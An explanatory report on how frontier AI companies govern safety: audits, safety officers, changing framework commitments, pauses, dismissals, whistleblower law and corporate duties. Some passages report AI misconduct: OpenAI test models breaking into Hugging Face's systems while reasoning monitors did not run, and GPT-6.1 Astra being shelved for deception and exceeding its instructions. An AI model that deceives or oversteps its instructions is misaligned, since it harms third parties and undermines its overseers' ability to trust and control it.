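Commitments to outside review were more common but often narrow. G42 promised annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic promised a review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had written a safeguards report without judging whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI provided for outside testing of its security and, at its discretion, its safeguards, but not for an audit of whether it followed its framework. None of the twelve companies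 committed to letting outside evaluators write their findings without interference.

Companies also had the most to learn from one another in governance. The median score was 20 percent, but combining the companies' best provisions would give 75 percent, the widest gap in any of the four groups. Stelling and colleagues suggest the problem is that companies haven't adopted known practices, since banks and nuclear operators worked out how to use risk officers and auditors long ago. AI companies can hire auditors even though nobody yet has a reliable method for estimating the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe.

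### Three lines of responsibility

Many established industries organise this work using the three lines model. The first line is the managers who take risks in the course of business and are responsible for controlling them. The second is specialists who set limits, monitor the managers and challenge their decisions. The third is internal auditors, who check the work of both and report to the board.

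At a frontier developer, the people who train and release a model would be responsible for its risks. A safety team would define the dangerous capabilities, review the test results and object if the safeguards looked weak. Internal auditors would later check whether the tests had happened as described and whether the safety team's objections had any effect. This separation, like the EU code's split between risk ownership and assurance, stops people from assessing their own work.

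Existing roles fit this scheme imperfectly. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group mostly advises and challenges, like a risk department at a bank. The group earned OpenAI a joint top score for challenging management, but that score was only 50 percent, partly because management can proceed without the group. Stelling and colleagues could not place Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Approving releases is a business decision, and overseeing compliance with the policy is a check on such decisions. If the same officer does both, someone else has to provide any real challenge.

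The distinction matters for the in-house safety teams that the accord's signatories are due to set up by 31 December. A company could comply with either a monitoring team that answers to the head of research or auditors who answer to the board. Only the auditors could report an unwelcome finding without going through the managers responsible for it.

### What an internal auditor would do

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe how such a unit could work. A chief audit executive would run it and report directly to the board, while also having access to senior management. Companies began to develop internal audit as a discipline in the 1930s, and it is now standard at listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. Their plan has five stages:

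1. Understand the organisation and its context.
2. Identify its risks and assess how serious they are.
3. List everything that could need an audit, which auditors call the "audit universe".
4. Draw up a plan and keep it current.
5. Carry out the audits and report the results.

The chief audit executive proposes the audit plan and the board approves it. Auditors visit departments according to risk rather than in turn. A team with access to an unreleased model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, might get several visits before the marketing department gets one.

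If the plan includes the procedure for approving releases, the auditors might choose three recent models and ask for the test reports, the safety team's advice and the final approvals. They would check that staff had tested the version the company released, since a model can change between testing and launch, and that any conditions attached to each approval had been met. They might also search the launch records for products that had skipped the procedure. They would then report to the board on what they found and what needed fixing.

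An audit like this examines governance. Gomez and colleagues distinguish it from audits of the models and audits of the systems around them. Testing a model's behaviour provides the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce specialists and can delay a release. The results also go out of date quickly as people discover new ways around a model's safeguards. System audits, which cover access controls, logging and monitoring, stay useful for longer and require more widely available skills. Governance audits are the cheapest and stay current the longest, because a company changes its approval procedures less often than its models.

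The cheaper audits can uncover serious problems. After its models attacked another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors for the models' reasoning "did not run" on the evaluations involved, as Not For Private Gain reports. An auditor could have found this gap without understanding the models, by asking for a list of evaluations and checking which ones had monitoring, though the audit might not have happened in time.

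Audits are hard to schedule in this industry. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a company could release about three between annual audits. Quarterly or continuous audits would catch problems sooner, but they would take more time from the engineers and safety staff whose work the auditors need to see.

A company also has to decide how much to show its auditors. An organisation chart reveals little that a rival could use. Model evaluations, code and system logs provide much better evidence but would do more damage if they leaked. A company can limit the risk by giving auditors different levels of access, making them work in a secure room or setting their access to expire. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, with an employee leading the unit and bringing in outside specialists. Employees can see more with less risk of a leak,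 but outsiders can more easily be independent of the people they audit.

Internal auditors would usually have no power to stop a release. They would give the board better information and depend on the directors to act on it, but directors may be reluctant to act in a company led by a dominant founder. In an earlier paper that Gomez and colleagues discuss, Jonas Schuett raises the related problem of keeping auditors independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

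### Responsibility without the power to refuse

If OpenAI's advisory group concluded that a model's safeguards were too weak, the chief executive could still decide they were adequate and release the model the next day. This would not necessarily break the company's decision-making rules, because the group would have given its advice and the chief executive would have considered it and accepted the remaining risk. The records would show who had objected, which would help anyone investigating later, but they would not have prevented the release.

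A named safety officer without independent authority is in the same position. It is somewhat useful to know whom to question after a failure, and a chief executive may hesitate to overrule a written objection that could later appear in court. But an officer who can't block a release may be blamed for someone else's decision, which gives capable people a good reason to turn down the job.

The argument for keeping safety officers inside management is nonetheless strong. By the time a board committee considers a release, the company has already trained the model, chosen the tests and planned the launch. An officer who attends the planning meetings can change those choices while changes are still easy to make. Anthropic's officer had a say over resources, and an early request for more safety staff may prevent more harm than an objection at the end of a project. Colleagues may also speak more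 freely to someone they work with every day than to a visiting director.

The July incident at OpenAI supports this argument. Employees had to decide how to test an unreleased model, how closely to supervise it and how soon to resume work after finding a problem. A committee of part-time directors could not have made those decisions as they arose, but a safety officer trusted by the research teams might have, and would not have needed the power to block a release to make them.

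But this kind of influence lasts only as long as management welcomes it. An officer whom the chief executive trusts may rarely need a veto. The veto becomes important when the two disagree about a valuable product and a competitor is about to launch its own. Kolter testified that OpenAI's committee had met no pushback when it used its authority. That is some evidence that a separate body can stop things without constant conflict, although two formal requests are a small sample.

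A company can combine the two arrangements. It could keep its safety officer in the management team, let the officer pause a release until a board committee had heard the dispute, and require the committee's consent to dismiss the officer. OpenAI already has most of the parts, with an advisory group that sees the evidence early and a committee that can halt a release. But under the Preparedness Framework, the group's recommendations go to the chief executive, and the framework's decision-making rules give the group no right to take a disagreement to the committee.

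## How have the promises and the structures held up under pressure?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) is the most thorough check on the 2023 White House commitments and covers all sixteen companies that eventually signed them. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company brings in outsiders to attack its models, and relies on evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

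The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple scored lowest with 13 percent, although it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. They did best on watermarking, where the average was 92 percent, but half of them made no audio or image models and earned the points largely because they had nothing to watermark.

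One indicator measured whether a company empowers its trust and safety team. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI failed, despite having the best overall score.

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and relies more on judgement. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, news reports and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic got the highest grade overall, a C+, and the highest for governance and accountability, a B. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, the same grade as Google DeepMind. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute says it wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies, so the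 grades are partly a campaigning tool.

### What a public score leaves out

As with the scores for safety frameworks, a zero in the White House study may mean only that a company published no proof. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company might sensibly keep the details of its model-weight security private.

Scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against them. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A high score also does not mean that a commitment changed anything. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, but any company selling a product would do this without a commitment.

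Most of these indicators are also fairly easy to satisfy. Publishing a list of a model's limitations is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than cancelling a launch, so a good score is weak evidence of how the company will behave when a promise becomes hard to keep. There are only a few cases of companies facing that choice, nearly all at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

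Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, set conditions for halting the use or training of a model. A model that crossed certain danger thresholds needed stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. If Anthropic couldn't put them in place immediately, it could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the weakness was in security against theft, delete the model's weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security was ready.

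The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits the company to delay in only two situations.

| Situation | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lacks the safeguards that a model needs | Interim measures, then withdrawal of the model or deletion of its weights | No general duty to stop; Anthropic must explain publicly why the benefits justify the risks |
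| Anthropic has a clear lead over its rivals | The same stopping rules | Delay as needed while the lead lasts |
| All close rivals have strong safety measures | The same stopping rules | Match or exceed those measures, with delay as needed |
| A close rival lacks strong safety measures | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if it acknowledges the overall risk and presses the US government to regulate | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing |

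Both remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these as models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose use in research has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress. Even for these models, the promises do not cover a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for rewriting the policy.

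#### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If careful companies stop while careless ones continue, it says, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

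Anthropic gave several other reasons when it announced the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. By early 2026 its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. The federal government had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. And a single company might not be able to implement some of the strictest safeguards, since researchers at RAND had judged security against the most capable state attackers to be "currently not possible".

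Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a more awkward reason for it, writing that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted by Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. But his point applies to any company that enforces its own stopping rule, because the people who decide whether a model has triggered the rule work for the company that would have to stop.

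#### Did Anthropic break its word?

The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its pledge. On the text alone, they are probably wrong, because the old policy already let the board amend it and let the company lower its safeguards in response to a reckless competitor. The better complaint is about the impression Anthropic gave, since GovAI's reviewers say that many people understood the pledge to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

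The same reviewers disliked the new policy at first and then partly came round to it. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a pledge the company wouldn't follow, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They still think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise to pause would have drawn far more scrutiny than publishing an alarming report. They also suggest commitments that Anthropic could easily have made on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before the release of models above a certain capability. This criticism is the hardest to answer, since requiring a board vote would hardly help a rival get ahead.

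Anthropic gave up the pledge before it became hard to keep, so nobody knows whether the company would have kept it. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue, "has not yet arisen".

The old policy did change some of what Anthropic built. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company developed classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and has committed to keeping them whatever its competitors do. A written rule that the chief executive and safety officer had a duty to apply thus produced a costly safeguard, but Anthropic could add it without giving up a product.

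The rewrite also strengthened some internal checks. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, the board and the Trust must now both approve the report making that argument. An April 2026 amendment let the Trust request an outside review of any risk report and gave it approval over the choice of reviewers. But a July amendment narrowed guaranteed access to the unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

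### Limits that other companies moved

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 revision allowed OpenAI to release a "high risk" model with appropriate safeguards, and could allow it to release even a "critical" risk model if a rival had already done so. OpenAI also decided to address political manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring users. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for safeguards.

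Both descriptions are partly right. A critique called *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new text clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, and much better on the danger from misaligned models used inside the company. But the safeguards sections didn't specify how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, so the critique concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

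That vagueness became a practical problem in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as having high capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety policies, argues that the classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous. Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the question before the release.

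Gallagher describes similar disputes at two other companies. A week after publishing its 50 percent limit for dishonesty on the MASK test, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later xAI model scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. In February 2026, Google released an updated version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model covered the update, then added that further tests had confirmed the system was safe to launch. Outsiders had to rely on a spokesperson for this, whereas they could check xAI's number themselves in minutes.

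The Future of Life Institute found that its four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain danger levels. In August 2026, OpenAI then announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework now that its models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

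Companies learn more about a danger as they get closer to it, so rewriting a threshold at that stage can be reasonable. But that is also when they have the most to gain from a looser rule. Requiring an outside body to approve each change, or a delay before a weaker version takes effect, would make it easier to tell the two motives apart.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's board has used a stronger power than any safety framework provides. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of the nonprofit that controls the company dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. No written rule required the dismissal, but they had the legal authority, and nobody in management could overrule them.

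The board's decision to remove Altman lasted five days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had offered to hire them. Many also had a financial interest because a planned sale of employees' shares was at risk. Sutskever changed sides and signed the letter. Altman returned, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board.

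The evidence is mixed on whether this was a case of safety losing to profit, as people often describe it. WilmerHale, a law firm hired to review the events, concluded in 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. Toner later said that Altman had on several occasions given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Her account makes the distinction between trust and safety less clear, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them about it.

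The directors formally had independent authority, but the company's value depended on staff who could leave within a week. The directors also explained very little at the time, which made it harder to win over employees. A board with a documented safety finding might have kept more support. A narrower power than dismissal may be easier to use. The Safety and Security Committee made two formal requests to delay a model, and its chair later said they had met no pushback. Neither request required anyone to choose between the committee and the chief executive.

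### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI stopped some research work in response. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the break-in, had reached the critical level for cyber capability. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

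Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company said the new security work had come at great cost and delayed its research, and it estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

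When OpenAI paused the Astra work, it cited its Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards for models at the critical level during development as well as before release. The two-week halt is harder to trace to a rule. OpenAI attributed it to the break-in, the Astra results and its rapid research progress, and said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. OpenAI did not say in either announcement who made the decision. It could have been the chief executive or the board committee, or the decision could have followed a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. Those possibilities would mean very different things for how well OpenAI's internal checks work.

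OpenAI also decided for itself when to start again. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, once its new requirements were in place, but still held back some smaller experiments. On 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as the company's first to reach the critical level for cybersecurity and as having much stronger protections against misuse. The delay was short by the standards of most industries, but long for one where rivals release new models every few months.

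The August changes included one rule that could outlast the pause. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This gives staff a more definite instruction to stop than the framework gives the advisory group, but it applies to a particular run on the company's computers, not the release of a model.

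Anthropic also found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations. Yet a few days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Either company could have been right about its own systems, but each decided for itself because they had no shared rule on what should follow such a breach.

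### Models that companies held back

OpenAI gave up a larger commercial opportunity in September when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had done poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

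This is the best evidence that a frontier developer will give up a product for safety without an order from outside. OpenAI had already paid to train the model, and it made the decision before any customer could be harmed. Some circumstances made the decision easier, though. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it still had a leading product. It was also under heavy scrutiny after the break-in and preparing for an expected stock market listing. And a deceptive model that ignored its instructions would have been a poor product as well as a dangerous one.

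The decision seems to have been a matter of judgement, since the framework's thresholds measure what a model is capable of, while Jain's reasons concerned how this one behaved. Jain explained the decision publicly but did not identify a committee or officer who had the final say. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The discretion that let OpenAI shelve the model would also have let it set a less strict standard for release.

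Anthropic also limited the release of Claude Mythos to selected companies, including Apple, because the model can exploit software vulnerabilities as well as find them, as MacRumors (2026) reported in August. Anthropic's scaling policy almost certainly did not require this, because its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic went further than its written policy, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

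In both cases, the companies showed more restraint than their rules required. This weakens the claim that voluntary safety work is only for show. It gives little support to the claim that the written promises are binding, because a company that holds back one model by choice can decide to release the next.

### Three dismissals

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

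The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

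Both accounts could be partly true. A company that lets evaluators see unreleased models needs rules on what staff may share, and an employee can break such a rule while raising a sound concern. Judging between the accounts would require the messages and the policies in force at the time. Either way, colleagues who are unsure what they may share will probably tell the next evaluator less, and outside evaluation depends on staff willing to point out what the evaluator has missed.

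The episode also shows that safety staff have little job protection. OpenAI's committee can delay a model, but management can dismiss the employees who would report problems to the committee.

### What protects staff who report a breach

Some protection comes from the companies' own policies. Anthropic's current policy keeps the anonymous reporting channel and lets staff take concerns to at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises to investigate promptly, update the board quarterly and protect whistleblowers from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. These are good provisions, but they belong to the same voluntary policy that the board can rewrite.

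SB 53 gives some employees in California a legal right. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee, or use a contract to silence one, for disclosing either of two things:

- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk
- a violation of SB 53 itself

The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the information, even if it turns out to be wrong. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates, and report to their officers and directors every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. That standard is demanding, so a vague explanation for a dismissal would be risky.

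The main weakness is that the law defines covered employees as only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who discovers a skipped test may not be covered, and neither may a contractor who runs the tests. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments to the bill for narrowing who qualifies and weakening safeguards that critics had wanted. "Illusion" is too strong for the safety staff whom the law covers but closer to the truth for everyone else, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law.

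The law also limits protection to disclosures made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. That list doesn't include journalists or private evaluators such as METR. A safety researcher who takes a concern to METR therefore can't count on SB 53 for protection, even though companies now invite evaluators in partly to hear such concerns.

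The danger has to be very large as well, unless the employee is reporting a violation of SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Staff reportedly gave warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. A warning that a test environment was insecure might not have met that definition, because the most likely result was an intrusion into another company's computers. Legal protection could then depend on whether the weakness also broke a promise in the company's published framework.

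## Who can enforce a company's charter and its directors' duties?

An employee who reports a skipped safety test may have some protection from dismissal, but has no right to make the company run it, and hardly anyone outside the company does either. If a chief executive releases a model without the review that a safety committee's charter requires, the board can discipline them. If the board does nothing, a customer or member of the public generally can't sue, because the charter gives outsiders no rights.

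Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, and Delaware law lets a board create committees by resolution. The board can dissolve them the same way unless a higher company rule prevents it. A safety rule is harder to remove if it is in the company's founding document, called the certificate of incorporation or charter, because changing that document normally takes a vote of the board and then a vote of the shareholders.

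### Shareholders and the duty of oversight

Shareholders have more rights than the public because directors owe duties to the company and its owners. The duty most relevant to safety is the duty of oversight, which dates from *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case about a healthcare company accused of paying doctors to refer patients. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure they receive information about the company's compliance with the law. He also called the claim that directors failed in this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

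The Delaware Supreme Court later confirmed that directors can breach the duty in two ways. They can make no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or they can set one up and then consciously ignore its warnings. A shareholder who suspects either has to get through several stages:

1. The shareholder asks to inspect the company's records and must give a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing. Since a change in the law in 2025, this mostly means formal documents such as board minutes.
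2. The claim belongs to the company, so the shareholder must show that the board can't be trusted to decide fairly whether to bring it.
3. The shareholder must then show that the directors acted in bad faith. Carelessness isn't enough, and most large Delaware companies exempt their directors from paying damages for it.
4. If the claim succeeds, the damages go to the company. People whom the product injured get nothing from this kind of lawsuit.

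Most claims fail at the second or third stage, before any trial. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to pass such reports on. The directors pointed to the company's compliance with food regulations and its government inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court said this didn't show the directors were monitoring food safety themselves, and let the case go ahead.

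A Delaware judge reached a similar result in the 2021 Boeing case, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors heard about it mainly when management chose to tell them. After the first crash, according to the complaint, they treated it largely as a public relations problem. The judge let both kinds of claim proceed, that the directors had no system for monitoring safety and that they ignored a warning. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. Neither case ended in a judgment that the directors were liable, so the two cases show only what plaintiffs need to avoid early dismissal.

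#### Breaking the law and taking a risk

Oversight claims are much stronger when a company has broken the law than when it has only taken a bad risk. Delaware judges let directors decide how much business risk to take, as long as they do not let the company break the law. In 2009, Citigroup shareholders lost a case accusing directors of ignoring signs that the mortgage market was collapsing. In 2022, shareholders of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers, lost a similar case.

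This distinction weakens shareholders' case when a safety framework is purely voluntary. If management skips a test that only the company's own policy requires, a judge may well treat this as a poor business decision. If a statute such as SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework, skipping the same test may be illegal, and directors with no means of finding out look much more like Blue Bell's directors. Such a law may therefore give shareholders a better case, even if only the state's attorney general can enforce it directly. This is a prediction, since the leading cases are about food, aircraft and medicines.

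The duty gives boards a reason to set up safety committees and keep minutes. But once these exist, a shareholder can hardly argue that there was no system, even if the system is poor. The shareholder must instead show that the directors ignored a warning. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face shows how difficult that could be. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to an internal evaluation on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. A shareholder would have to prove that the directors knew of the activity and consciously did nothing, and the public doesn't know whether anyone had told the safety committee.

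Officers can be sued too. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility. A head of safety with a written job description would find it hard to deny that reporting a serious danger to the board was part of the job. A voluntary document that assigns a safety duty to a particular officer can therefore have legal effect, although only the company, or a shareholder suing on its behalf, could bring the claim.

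### What public benefit status adds

Both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. Delaware law requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in the certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

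The people affected can't enforce the balance. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe them no duty based on their interest in the public benefit, and only shareholders with at least 2 percent of the company's shares can sue over the balance. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2 percent.

This makes a public offering important for Anthropic. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, valued the company at $965 billion, so 2 percent of the shares would cost about $19 billion. Only a handful of investors could own that much. After a listing, almost any pension fund or a few thousand small shareholders acting together could buy enough shares to sue.

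Winning would still be difficult, because a balancing decision stands if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. A board could record that it had considered the danger from a model and still decide to release it. Directors with no personal interest in the decision also don't normally have to pay damages for getting the balance wrong. There has been very little litigation over the balance since Delaware created this type of company in 2013, so directors and shareholders have few court rulings to guide them.

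The duty is probably more useful as a defence. If investors sued over the cost of a delayed release, the directors could cite their legal obligation to consider the public. This gives a board more freedom to act cautiously, but it doesn't make a reckless board do so.

Public benefit corporations must report on their progress at least every two years, but only to their shareholders, and nobody independent has to check the report. Anthropic has chosen to publish one annually. The *2026 Public Benefit Report* includes closing comments from Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and organises its assessment around five "pillars". One pillar is that AI safety should be a universal practice "backstopped by law", so Anthropic measures its success partly by legal backing that its corporate form can't provide.

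### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

Because a nonprofit controls OpenAI's business, public officials have a role there that they don't have at an ordinary company. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The attorney general can therefore go to court for members of the public who have no standing to sue on their own. California's attorney general has a similar role supervising charitable assets in that state.

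Both officials used this position when OpenAI wanted to restructure. In September 2025, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, they warned OpenAI's board that safe deployment would be "required and enforced" by their offices, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). The following month, they agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for commitments. The most detailed public text is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October. Its main safety terms are as follows.

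| Subject | What the California agreement provides |
|---|---|
| The safety committee | It has the same power to halt a release as under Delaware's terms. A contract between the nonprofit and the for-profit company must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions |
| Directors' duties | On safety and security, the for-profit company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests |
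| Control of the board | The nonprofit alone appoints the for-profit company's directors, and it can remove them |
| Notice of changes | The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission, a significant cut in its own rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority |
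| Disputes | The Superior Court in San Francisco decides them, and neither side can end the agreement alone |

The rule on directors' duties is the largest departure from an ordinary public benefit corporation, because it replaces the balancing of interests with a single consideration. OpenAI had to write it into the for-profit company's certificate. A director who voted to release a dangerous model because the company needed the revenue would breach the rule. The breach would be hard to prove, though, because the director could say that OpenAI must stay at the frontier to fulfill its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. The rule can probably be enforced only against directors who leave a record of their financial reasons.

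OpenAI must give California at least three weeks' notice before moving its headquarters, but the agreement sets no minimum notice period for cutting the safety committee's powers, so one day's notice would presumably be enough. The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, and the nonprofit's board decides whether to give them up.

#### What the attorneys general could do

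The agreement sets no fines. If OpenAI broke it, California's attorney general would have to persuade a judge of the breach and ask for an order, such as one requiring the company to restore the committee's authority or comply with its decision to halt a release. Ignoring the order would put OpenAI in contempt of court. This process is slower than seeking penalties under a final FTC order, but halting a release would matter far more to the public than a fine.

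The attorney general also "reserves all rights", and so keeps the usual powers over charities. California's decision not to object depended on OpenAI having given accurate and complete information. If the company had hidden something important, the attorney general could in principle challenge the restructuring itself, though a judge would be reluctant to undo it after investors had committed billions of dollars.

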